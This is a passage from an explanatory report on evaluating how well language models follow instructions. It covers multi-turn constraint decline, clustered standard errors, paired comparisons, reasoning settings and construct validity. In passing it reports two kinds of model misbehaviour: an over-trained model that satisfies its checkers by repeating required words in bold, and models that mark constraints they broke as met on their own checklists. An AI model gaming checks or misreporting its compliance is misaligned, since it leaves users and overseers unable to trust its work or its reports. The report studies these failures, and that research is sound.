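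Differences in list length can't easily explain better results on later constraints, since later positions occur only in longer lists, where most models did worse. The jump at position 19 is weaker evidence because only about 400 prompts have a position 19 and about 200 have a position 20, and the researchers did not directly balance which constraints appear in each position. Comparing the same constraint at different positions in lists of equal length would control for both list length and the choice of constraint.

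Vasileva put the constraints in random order and found almost no relationship between a constraint's position and success in meeting it, with an average correlation of magnitude 0.03. Order may matter more when constraints contradict each other and the model has to choose between them, which is different from overlooking one. In *ConInstruct* (2025), models were more likely to follow the later of two conflicting constraints.

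In a conversation, a constraint's position also reflects how long ago the user stated it. Xu and colleagues found no decline in the share of tasks solved across conversations of four to ten user turns. The share rose by 0.53 points per turn, with a standard error of 0.46, which is indistinguishable from no trend. Models also followed constraints from the opening turn as often as more recent ones. However, the first constraint always came in the opening turn, so the effects of its age and of conversation length can't be fully separated.

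Longer conversations gave a different result. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *SEQUOR*, tested 11 models on conversations of 50 turns, using constraints taken from real chats. They excluded constraints that models often met without being asked. A judging model checked every reply, and a reply counted as a success only if it met all the constraints then in force. The table gives the average fall in accuracy from the first turn to the last:

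| How the user gives constraints | Average fall |
|---|---|
| One at the start | 26% |
| Three at the start | 38% |
| One at the start, then two more added over time | 63% |
| A random mixture of additions and replacements | 27% |

The 63% figure partly reflects the number of constraints, since these conversations start with one and end with three. But models also did worse once all three applied than when they had received all three at the start. The accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model overall, fell less, by at most 12% with a single constraint or the random mixture, by 25% with three constraints at the start and by 40% when constraints accumulated.

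Conversation length may partly explain the difference from ComplexIF, since a decline too small to detect over ten turns could become obvious over 50. Another possible reason is that strong models wrote ComplexIF's earlier replies in advance, while in SEQUOR each model continues from its own replies. When a model breaks a constraint in SEQUOR, that reply stays in the conversation, and the model may imitate it in later replies.

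Some models in SEQUOR may also have lost access to the instruction. When a conversation became too long for a model to process, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the earliest part, which could include a constraint from the first turn. This can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell in the random mixture, where every active constraint had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

When the user replaced an old constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even late in the conversation, but then fell faster than it had after the first turn. So a long conversation doesn't by itself prevent a model from following a new instruction. Repeating the original constraint late in the conversation would help to show whether models lose track of it or copy their earlier mistakes, especially if some conversations also replaced the replies that broke the constraint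 with ones that followed it.

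## How certain and repeatable the score is

A model that scores 90% on one set of prompts might score 88% on another, equally good set. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. About 95% of the time, the two are within 1.96 standard errors of each other. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced tests of language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

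How uncertain a score is depends on what it is meant to describe. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider range of similar questions. Benchmark accuracy may be enough for a company that sends a model the same 300 prompts every day. But most readers use a score to judge how the model would do on other prompts, which is less certain because the test might happen to contain easy ones.

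### Why five constraints are not five observations

Suppose a test has 300 prompts with five constraints each, and a model meets 90% of the 1,500 constraints. If every result were an independent observation, the standard error of the constraint rate would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,500) = 0.0077,

or about 0.8 percentage points. But misses tend to fall in the same responses, so the fifth result from one response usually adds less information than a result from a new prompt.

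The *within-response correlation*, ρ, measures how closely the results from one response are related. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if a response always meets all its constraints or misses them all. With *k* constraints per prompt, the number of independent results that would be equally informative is

total constraints / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 1,500 checks give about as much information as 682 independent checks. The standard error is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 682) = 0.0115, and the 95% range widens from 88.5–91.5% to 87.7–92.3%.

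| Within-response correlation | Equivalent independent checks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,500 | 0.0077 |
| 0.1 | 1,071 | 0.0092 |
| 0.2 | 833 | 0.0104 |
| 0.3 | 682 | 0.0115 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.0173 |

A correlation of 0.3 is fairly high. Vasileva's test gave an average of 0.067, and Xu and colleagues' results for tasks with two constraints imply values from about 0.07 to 0.23, depending on the model.

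Evaluators don't need to know the correlation in advance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the *clustered standard error*, which uses the results themselves:

SE = √(SE₀² + (1/*n*²) × Σ (*s*ₐ − *s̄*)(*s*ᵦ − *s̄*)).

Here SE₀ is the simple standard error, *n* is the number of constraints, *s̄* is the constraint rate, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different constraints, *a* and *b*, in the same response. The example has 300 × 20 = 6,000 such pairs, and the products average 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.027. The second term is 6,000 × 0.027 / 1,500² = 0.000072. Adding SE₀², which is 0.00006, and taking the square root gives 0.0115 again.

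The correction can be larger when more results are related. Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for real models. The clustered one was three times as large on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in many languages.

The prompt average and the full-compliance rate have one value per response, so the simple formula works if the prompts are unrelated. They can still be less certain than the constraint rate. With 300 prompts and a full-compliance rate of 70%, the standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30 / 300) = 0.026, more than twice that of the constraint rate in the example.

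### Resampling whole prompts

The *bootstrap* is another way to find the standard error. A program draws 300 prompts at random from the original 300, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all five results for each prompt it draws. The program calculates the score for this new set and repeats the process several thousand times. The standard deviation of these scores is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them give the range.

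Drawing individual constraints instead of prompts would separate related results and bring back the error of 0.0077. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, since the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for scores with complicated formulas, such as an average by constraint type or a score with dependencies, because the program only has to recalculate the score for each new sample.

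Related prompts should also stay together. In ManyIFEval, where each request appears in ten versions, the program should draw whole requests with all their versions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. Evaluators can use the Python library *evalci* (2026) to calculate clustered standard errors and compare models on shared questions.

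### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Suppose a second model scores 87.5% on the same 300 prompts, 2.5 points below the first, and also has a standard error of 0.0115. If the models had answered separate sets of prompts, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.0115² + 0.0115²) = 0.0163.

The 95% range for the difference would run from −0.7 to 5.7 points, so the second model could easily be the better one.

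A *paired comparison* takes the difference between the models on each prompt and then averages the differences. Some prompts are hard for both models, and subtracting one result from the other removes much of that shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error becomes

√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂).

With *r* = 0.5, this is 0.0115, and the range is 0.2 to 4.8 points. The same responses now give reasonable evidence that the first model is better. To do this with the bootstrap, the program resamples the prompts, keeping both models' results for each prompt together, and recalculates the difference between the scores for each resample.

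Pairing is especially effective when each model also answers every prompt several times. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Without pairing or repeated answers, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Either method alone reduces this to 8 points, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come only from tests with right and wrong answers, so the gain could differ for tests of constraints.

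### Prompts, samples and wordings

When someone repeats a test, the prompts, their wording, and the model's response to each prompt can all change. Collecting more data on one of these does not necessarily reduce the uncertainty from the others.

Suppose a model answers *m* prompts *K* times each. If *B* is the variance between prompts in the chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between responses to the same prompt, then

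variance of the score = (*B* + *W* / *K*) / *m*.

More samples shrink only the second term, while more prompts shrink both. In an example from Miller, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes *B* = 1/12 and *W* = 1/6. The standard errors are then:

| Design | Responses needed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 prompts, one sample each | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 300 prompts, four samples each | 1,200 | 2.0 points |
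| 300 prompts, unlimited samples | Unlimited | 1.7 points |
| 1,200 prompts, one sample each | 1,200 | 1.4 points |

If good prompts are easy to write, adding 900 new ones is more useful than collecting three extra responses to each old one. Repeated samples make more sense when prompts are hard to write, or when two similar models do poorly on the same prompts and pairing has already removed most of the variation between prompts.

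Miller advises against setting a model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero just to reduce variation, because this changes what the test measures. At zero temperature, the model picks the most likely next word each time (*greedy decoding*). Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly varies across true-or-false questions, spread evenly between one third and 1. Its average score is 67%, but at zero temperature it gets every question with a chance above one half right and the rest wrong, which raises its score to 75%. Zero temperature doesn't guarantee identical results either. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites an earlier finding that differences in computing infrastructure alone could produce a standard deviation of up to nine points in accuracy.

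Wording adds more uncertainty to the score when the prompts share the same phrasing. If 300 prompts all say "use the past tense" and a model happens to respond badly to that phrase, adding more prompts with the same phrase won't reduce the resulting error. Suppose the choice of phrase typically moves the constraint rate by 2 points, and the standard error from everything else is 1.15 points. The total standard error is √(1.15² + 2²) = 2.3 points. Using ten times as many prompts lowers it only to 2.0, but spreading the original 300 evenly over four phrasings lowers it to about 1.5.

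Estimates of how much wording matters vary widely. Messing tried four wordings of the prompt for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes that kept a prompt's meaning lowered scores by up to about 21% and accounted for as much as half of the variation in performance. The findings are compatible because the *Brittlebench* figures are the largest effects across many tests and kinds of change.

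The share of variance that comes from repeated runs also depends on what a test scores. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), repeated runs of the same model accounted for about 11% of the variance in originality but 34% of the variance in fluency. Evaluators can estimate this share for their own constraints with a small trial that uses several wordings of each prompt and several samples of each wording.

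### Succeeding on average and succeeding every time

Repeated samples can also answer a different question, namely whether a model succeeds every time. Suppose model X always passes 80% of the prompts and always fails the rest, while model Y has an 80% chance of passing any prompt on each attempt. With five samples per prompt, the expected results are:

| Model | Average over samples | Prompts passed all five times | Prompts passed at least once |
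|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Y | 80% | 33% | 99.97% |

The average pass rate across responses estimates how often a single response succeeds, and extra samples make that estimate more precise. Requiring every response to pass is a stricter standard that gets harder to meet as samples are added. A model with a 99% chance of passing a prompt passes it ten times in a row about 90% of the time but 100 times in a row only about 37% of the time, so this kind of score means little without the number of attempts.

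A user who sends the same request every day and can't check the results would care most about the column for passing all five times. The last column suits someone with a checker that can pick out a good response. Dong and colleagues found that when a checker could choose from three samples for each prompt, the small model Qwen3-4B gave more reliable results than single answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model they tested.

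### Ten related prompts in IFEval++

Dong and colleagues applied the stricter standard to related prompts instead of repeated samples. They were partly prompted by a trial with Qwen3-8B, in which a change as small as "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could turn many passes into failures. Their test, IFEval++, has 541 cases, one for each IFEval prompt. Each case contains the original prompt and nine variants:

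- three rephrasings, which ask for the same thing in different words
- three with an extra constraint, which the checkers ignore
- three with a changed constraint or task, such as "around 450 words" instead of "at least 400 words"

A language model wrote the variants, and another model checked for faulty ones by comparing each prompt with the code that would score it. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, the second model caught all but three.

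Dong and colleagues tested 46 models, 20 proprietary and 26 open, normally with greedy decoding. A response passed only if it met all the scored constraints under strict checking, and a case passed only if all ten responses did. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original IFEval | All ten prompts passed | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.9% | 78.4% | 18.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.1% | 71.0% | 22.9% |
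| Gemma 3 27B | 84.3% | 61.6% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.6% | 27.9% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% | 22.2% | 61.8% |

GPT-5 had the highest score on both measures and the smallest relative fall. In absolute terms, it lost 17.5 points.

Much of this fall comes from having ten chances to fail. If GPT-5 passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time, it would pass all ten in only 66% of cases. It passed all ten in 78.4%, so its failures were concentrated in certain cases. The fall doesn't mean that GPT-5 usually fails when a user rephrases a request. Running the original prompt ten times at a normal temperature would show how much of the fall comes from ordinary variation between samples.

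The variants also differ in how much they change the prompt. GPT-5 passed the original and all three rephrasings in 90.4% of cases, the original and the three changed tasks in 88.7%, and the original and the three prompts with an extra constraint in 86.5%. Only the first figure involves changes in wording alone, since the other two also reflect the model's ability to handle slightly different requests.

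Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on IFEval but 7th on IFEval++. Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that reliability is a separate quality from accuracy. The change in rank is less dramatic than it looks because many of the models have similar scores. On IFEval, Gemma scored only 3.3 points below the model in 7th place. On IFEval++, the models from 2nd to 8th place all scored between 61.2% and 63.4%. With 541 cases, a score near 62% has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A paired comparison could separate some of these models, but Gemma's exact place is uncertain.

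### Switching reasoning on or off

A model's settings can affect its score more than any of the variation above. Many recent models let users switch reasoning on or off. When Xu and colleagues switched it on for Qwen3.5 27B in the program-checked part of ComplexIF, the full-compliance rate rose from 22.3% to 37.6%. The rate for the smaller Qwen3.5 9B rose from 16.0% to 28.0%. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7%, 16.5% and 23.1% at its three levels of reasoning effort. The test had 1,245 tasks, so these gains are far too large to be due to chance.

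Turning reasoning on or off can also change the ranking. In the main comparison, Xu and colleagues ran the proprietary models with reasoning on and most of the open ones with it off. Qwen3.5 27B scored 22.2% there, below Claude Opus 4.6's 31.5%. With reasoning on, it scored 37.6%, which would have put it ahead of Opus.

*When Thinking Fails* found the opposite in 2025. Thirteen of 14 models did worse on IFEval when the prompt told them to reason step by step, and Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. But most of these models had no built-in reasoning mode. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one, scored only 0.4 points lower with that mode on. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 1.9 points below DeepSeek-V3, although the two also differ in their training.

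Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, made a more controlled comparison by running the same models on the same IFEval prompts with reasoning on and off. All five Qwen3 models did slightly worse with it on, by 0.55 to 3.52 points. Of four Hunyuan models, three improved by 1.5 to 3.3 points and one stayed the same. The table compares results from the three studies:

| Model | Source of reasoning | Test | Score | Without | With |
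|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | Built-in mode | ComplexIF | Full compliance | 22.3% | 37.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Step-by-step prompt | IFEval | Constraints met, loose | 75.2% | 59.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Built-in mode | IFEval | Constraints met, loose | 90.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Built-in mode | IFEval | Full compliance, strict | 76.2% | 73.9% |
| Hunyuan-4B | Built-in mode | IFEval | Full compliance, strict | 61.4% | 64.7% |

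The choice of score probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Senthil Kumar calculated both the constraint rate and the full-compliance rate, and the two rates fell by similar amounts for every Qwen3 model. The large losses came from giving older models step-by-step prompts, while the large gains came from testing newer models with built-in reasoning on a harder test. On IFEval, built-in reasoning produced only small gains and losses.

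Those small changes are also uncertain. With reasoning on, Qwen3-14B passed about 26 prompts it had failed with reasoning off and failed about 29 it had passed, a net loss of three out of 541. The paired standard error is roughly √(26 + 29) / 541, or 1.4 points, so the loss of 0.55 points could easily be chance. Even the largest loss, 3.52 points for Qwen3-1.7B, is only about 1.8 standard errors. All five models scored lower, which is somewhat stronger evidence of a real loss, though they belong to one family and answered the same prompts.

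The overall changes hide larger ones for particular constraints. Senthil Kumar found that reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' scores by 5.3 points on constraints that require counting or coordinating the whole answer, but lowered them by 8.5 points on constraints where a single stray character is a failure. Kumar chose these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, but the same pattern then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Longer answers explain much of the loss, which was only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths.

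This may help explain the gains on ComplexIF, where some constraints need planning, such as starting each sentence with the last word of the one before. Nobody has tested that explanation by running the same models on both tests with the same settings. Reasoning can still lower newer models' scores on some tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests how models handle individual characters, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without reasoning and 0.819 with it when the prompt included one example.

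The effect of reasoning also depends on temperature. When Xu and colleagues combined reasoning with greedy decoding, Qwen3.5 9B repeated itself until it reached the output limit on 72.9% of tasks, so it could have passed at most 27%, however well it followed instructions. With the developer's recommended settings, this happened on 2.1% of tasks. Those settings use a temperature of 1.0 with reasoning and 0.7 without, so the reported gain from reasoning compares configurations that also differ in temperature.

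Evaluators should fix the reasoning mode, temperature, output limit and any system prompt before the test, and publish them with the score. They should also state how they scored responses that were cut off by the output limit. Xu and colleagues count these as failures, which is reasonable when the user receives no answer, but it means that a higher output limit could raise the same model's score.

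## What an adherence score shows about instruction-following

Suppose a model meets 90% of the constraints in the volcano prompt and its variants, the checkers are accurate and the standard error is small. The score then shows how often the model meets those five constraints. Anyone who says the model follows instructions well is also claiming that it would meet other kinds of constraint, still does what the user wanted, and would behave the same way outside the test.

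### Meeting constraints of a new kind

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether skill on IFEval's 25 types of instruction carries over to others. The researchers wrote 58 new types that a program can check and combined most of them with requests from real chatbot users to make 300 prompts. One constraint requires the response to have two statements for every question, and another requires at least ten palindromes.

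GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, which tests constraints that are not in IFEval. Tülu 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on IFBench and 82.4% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval, meaning they have learned its particular constraints rather than a general skill.

The lower scores don't prove this, because the new constraints are also harder. Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately included challenging ones, and even a model never trained on IFEval would probably be better at avoiding commas than at producing ten palindromes. Their training experiments are better evidence. In one, they changed only the numbers in the constraints, for example by training on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and testing on 1 to 20. The model did consistently worse than one trained on the same range as the test. So part of the skill depended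 on the values used in training, even when the type of constraint was familiar.

But some skill does carry over. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an earlier version of Tülu 3 on IFEval's constraints and 29 additional types, with checkers providing the reward:

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
| IFBench, overall | 25.5% | 44.6% |
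| IFBench, counting | 45.3% | 53.1% |
| IFBench, formatting | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, rules about words | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, rules about sentences | 13.3% | 36.7% |

The 19-point gain on IFBench probably overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar constraints, because some of the types used in training closely resemble those in the test. For example, both lists include placing a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence and using palindromes. Training on more of IFEval's constraint types made little difference to the IFBench score.

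IFBench has since become a common test, and Artificial Analysis includes it in *All evaluations*, a list of tests for comparing models. A high score from a recent model is weaker evidence of general skill than it would have been in 2025, because the constraints and checkers are public and developers could have trained on them. The same types of constraint remain hard in longer conversations, where the best model that Xu and colleagues tested fully complied on fewer than half of the tasks.

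Training models on a wider variety of requirements may help them follow instructions. Goldstein and colleagues describe two projects, AdvancedIF and ComplexConstraints, in which experts wrote the criteria for judging each response. Using such criteria as rewards also improved models' results on instruction-following tests not used in training.

### Meeting constraints while still doing the task

Yoon and colleagues found that adding a constraint lowered the quality of models' answers, but they relied on language models to rate the answers. Tasks with a correct answer allow a firmer test. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave models math problems, coding problems and questions that require combining several facts. For each problem a model solved, they extracted five constraints that its correct answer already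 met, covering method, length, style, keywords and structure. They then gave the model the same problem with those constraints added, so repeating its first answer would have solved the problem and met the constraints.

The table gives each model's IFEval score and the percentage of previously solved problems that it solved again:

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Combining facts | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
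| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 82.4 | 92.2 | 62.4 | 92.1 |

GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are less than three points apart on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 mini failed about half of the coding problems it had solved before, while Claude failed 7%. DeepSeek's model has the lowest IFEval score of the five models but did almost as well as Claude on coding.

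Any change to a prompt can make a model fail a problem that it barely solved before. Qi and colleagues checked for this by rewording mathematics problems to match the length of the versions with constraints. On average, six models solved 94.6% of the reworded problems and 89.4% of those with constraints. So about half of the loss in mathematics occurred without any constraints, although Qi and colleagues call the effect of rewording negligible. They didn't run this check on coding or combining facts, where the losses were larger.

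Some of the failures are also less serious than others. Qi and colleagues read 50 of them and found reasoning errors, but also correct solutions with a missing unit or the wrong format. Such solutions still count as failures if another program has to read the answer, but they don't show that the constraints made the model reason badly.

A model can score high on adherence despite this damage. In another experiment, eight models had to include between 1 and 16 keywords from their own correct answers to mathematics problems. They met over 94% of these constraints on average but solved only 84% of the problems. The volcano prompt can't reveal such a loss because it has no correct answer.

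### Satisfying the checker without serving the request

Training on checkable constraints can widen the gap between adherence and usefulness. Pyatkin and colleagues give an extreme example from a model they had trained too heavily on constraints. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and required at least 972 words, six highlighted sections, and the words "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview". The model wrote those five words in bold over and over, a kind of reply that can satisfy every checker without solving the problem.

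They also tried to prevent this by combining the checkers with a preference model, which predicts how much people would like a response. A response that satisfied the checkers earned a bonus of 1 if its preference score was above 7 and lost 0.5 otherwise. AlpacaEval 2, in the last column, uses a language model to judge general answer quality:

| Tülu 3 version | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
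| Before constraint training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Trained with checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Trained with checkers and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The combined reward prevented most of the loss in answer quality but also most of the gain on IFBench. The two training runs differed in other settings too, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

A judge may mark answers down simply because some constraints require awkward text. That could explain why GPT-4.1 rated the trained model's IFBench answers lower when it was given the requests without their constraints. It explains the drop on AlpacaEval 2 less well, because most of that benchmark's requests don't have such constraints. The training seems to have also changed how the model answers ordinary requests. But the damage was limited, since the model's scores on standard tests of mathematics, knowledge and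 reasoning fell by at most 2.3 points.

Some loopholes in a checker will not affect training. Shang and colleagues proved, in their simplified setting, that a wrong reward has little effect if the model almost never produces the response that earns it. The longer the training, the rarer that response must be at the start for this guarantee to hold. Before training, developers can therefore sample many responses and look for any that already exploit the checkers.

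Checkers can also be wrong about the constraint itself. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows sample answers with their verdicts. One prompt asked for quotations nested at least three levels deep. The answer nested them only two deep and still passed, possibly because the program mistook apostrophes for quotation marks. Another answer, to a question about how to respond to corruption, repeated "labyrinth within labyrinth" several times in a row. It failed because the prompt had asked for "labyrinth" exactly five times, but the correct count would not have made it a better answer.

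In a few cases, meeting the constraint means not answering the user. One of IFBench's constraints requires the model to output a given sentence and ignore all other requests. This is a fair test of precision, but passing it doesn't show whether a model can satisfy a constraint and help the user at the same time.

### Why a model misses a constraint

A 0 in the result table doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the constraint, lacked the skill to meet it, or prioritized something else, and each of these problems needs a different fix.

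Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, tested whether models lose track of constraints during a conversation. The 486 human-labelled items discussed earlier come from this study. Seven models developed research proposals from 38 briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, such as a budget limit. Over six turns, the user asked for changes such as making the proposal more novel or adding a component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof also asked the model to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation.

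The restatements were 97.3% accurate, and most of the errors came from answers that reached an output limit. Yet many final proposals broke or stretched at least one constraint that the model had just restated correctly. The share ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42.1% to 98.7% with GPT-5.4 as judge.

Most of the failures were less serious than these percentages suggest. A single stretched constraint counted against a proposal, and Opus classified 91% of the failures as stretches rather than clear violations. Even Llama missed only about 15% of its individual constraints. But human raters also found more clear violations under pressure, with at least one in 36.6% of the proposals they read from these conversations, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

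The results rule out simple forgetting, since the constraints were still in the conversation and the models could repeat them. They don't show that the models understood how the constraints applied, because repeating a constraint takes less understanding than applying it. The user's later requests may also have influenced the models more than the original brief did. For example, a request to add a component makes a cost limit harder to meet, even if a careful writer could satisfy both. Having the model return to the brief during the conversation helped some models but not others. The failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama.

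An explanation in the model's own words is better evidence of understanding than a restatement, but it isn't enough to establish understanding. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When the models had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at both writing and editing examples. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when deciding whether an example was valid. The published figure for this last task is 0.55, on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

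In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't. It probably failed at writing the line rather than at understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept and later to say which it was. GPT-4o's answer contradicted its original attempt in about 32% of cases. For o3-mini, a reasoning model, the figure was under 2%.

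Mancoridis and colleagues argue that someone who can define a concept correctly can normally use it, so the models' mistakes are unlike human ones. They support this with examples of errors that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make, but they didn't give people the same tasks. Many people could define a Shakespearean sonnet and still fail to write one. The tested models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The study does establish that a correct definition can't show that a later mistake was deliberate or careless, because the model may lack the skill to apply what it has explained.

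Models' reports on their own compliance are poor evidence too. In Kruthof's study, the final proposals usually included a checklist of constraints. A judge found 229 cases in which a proposal broke or stretched a constraint on its checklist, and the model had marked the constraint as met in 223 of them. Some of these cases were borderline, but the model marked none of them as missed.

### When earlier examples contradict the instruction

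The clearest evidence that something can outweigh an instruction comes from tasks so simple that lack of skill can't explain the failures. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, told models to give a fixed answer, such as "USA", to every question in a conversation. They inserted between 1 and 50 earlier replies in which the assistant had answered "EU" instead, and checked which answer the model gave next. Other instructions asked for full responses, such as translations into Russian when the earlier replies were in French.

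The table shows how often models followed the instruction, averaged over all lengths of conversation:

| Model | Fixed answer | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 62% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1% | 32% |
| Hermes-4 70B, without reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Average of 13 models | 27% | 43% |

Qwen3-235B can write "USA", so its 1% adherence score can't reflect a lack of skill. It might instead have treated the user's silence about the earlier replies as a sign that "EU" was acceptable. This objection is reasonable, although the instruction explicitly covered every question in the conversation.

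The content of the instruction also mattered. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of instructions to repeat statements such as "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but only 6% of instructions to repeat their opposites. The user was equally silent in both cases and the sentences were equally easy to write, so the model's existing tendencies affected whether it followed the instruction or the examples.

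*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* found a similar effect of habit in small models, which often did a familiar task the usual way when told to do something different. Their correct answers to the usual task showed that they could handle the input, but not that they had understood the unusual instruction.

Reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it on and off. Hermes-4 70B's rate rose from 2% to 68% for fixed answers, and GPT-5.2's rose from 57% to 92% for full responses. But Hermes sometimes interpreted the prompt correctly, working out that it should follow the instruction, and still gave the other answer.

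The influence of earlier replies on later ones supports the suggestion that models copied their own mistakes in SEQUOR, the test with 50-turn conversations. Even one sentence can affect how a model interprets a word. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following (2026)*, the prompt gave a word a new meaning and then used it in a single sentence. The models' interpretation depended on how that sentence related to the new definition.

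Two other studies look for the stage at which a failure arises. Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, examined the information in models' internal layers during five yes-or-no judgment tasks. They found that instructions had more effect while the model was producing its answer than while it was processing the input. This fits the idea that many failures arise during writing, though making a yes-or-no judgment is much simpler than writing a text that meets five constraints.

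*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks (2026)* uses models' written reasoning to locate failures, including mistakes about what counts as an instruction. Suppose a company tells its assistant not to share project details with outsiders, and an outsider emails to ask when the next product will be released. The email is only information if the user wants a summary of the inbox, but if the user wants replies to every email, the assistant has to recognize that answering this one would break the company's rule.

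Evaluators can narrow down the cause of a miss with a few follow-up tests. For a model that often leaves out the negation in the volcano prompt, they could try these:

| Follow-up test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Sort sentences into negative and positive | The model misunderstands the constraint |
| Write a sentence with a negation and no other constraints | The model lacks the skill, if it passed the first test |
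| Write the full sentence again with the other constraints added one at a time | The constraint whose addition causes the failure is interfering |

Evaluators could also ask the model to revise a finished answer to meet the constraint. After Pyatkin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on constraints, it met 45.9% of IFBench constraints when answering a request directly and 71.7% when rewriting an existing answer. This model seems to have had difficulty answering and complying at the same time. But a model trained the same way from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse when rewriting, so this isn't a general rule.

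### What the five constraints cover

*Construct validity* is how well a score serves as evidence of the ability a test's designers want to measure. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were open to dispute.

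Researchers also define "instruction-following" differently, and the five constraints in the volcano prompt cover little of it on any definition. The table applies several of the questions that Bean and colleagues discuss:

| Kind of validity | Question | Answer for the volcano prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the important parts of the ability? | No. It leaves out length, layout, tone, conditions and multi-step tasks |
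| Ecological | Does it resemble real use? | Only slightly. Few people ask for a sentence containing a negation |
| Convergent | Does the score agree with tests of similar abilities? | Unknown until the same models take both |
| Discriminant | Does the score differ from tests of other abilities? | Uncertain. It may partly measure skill at grammar |

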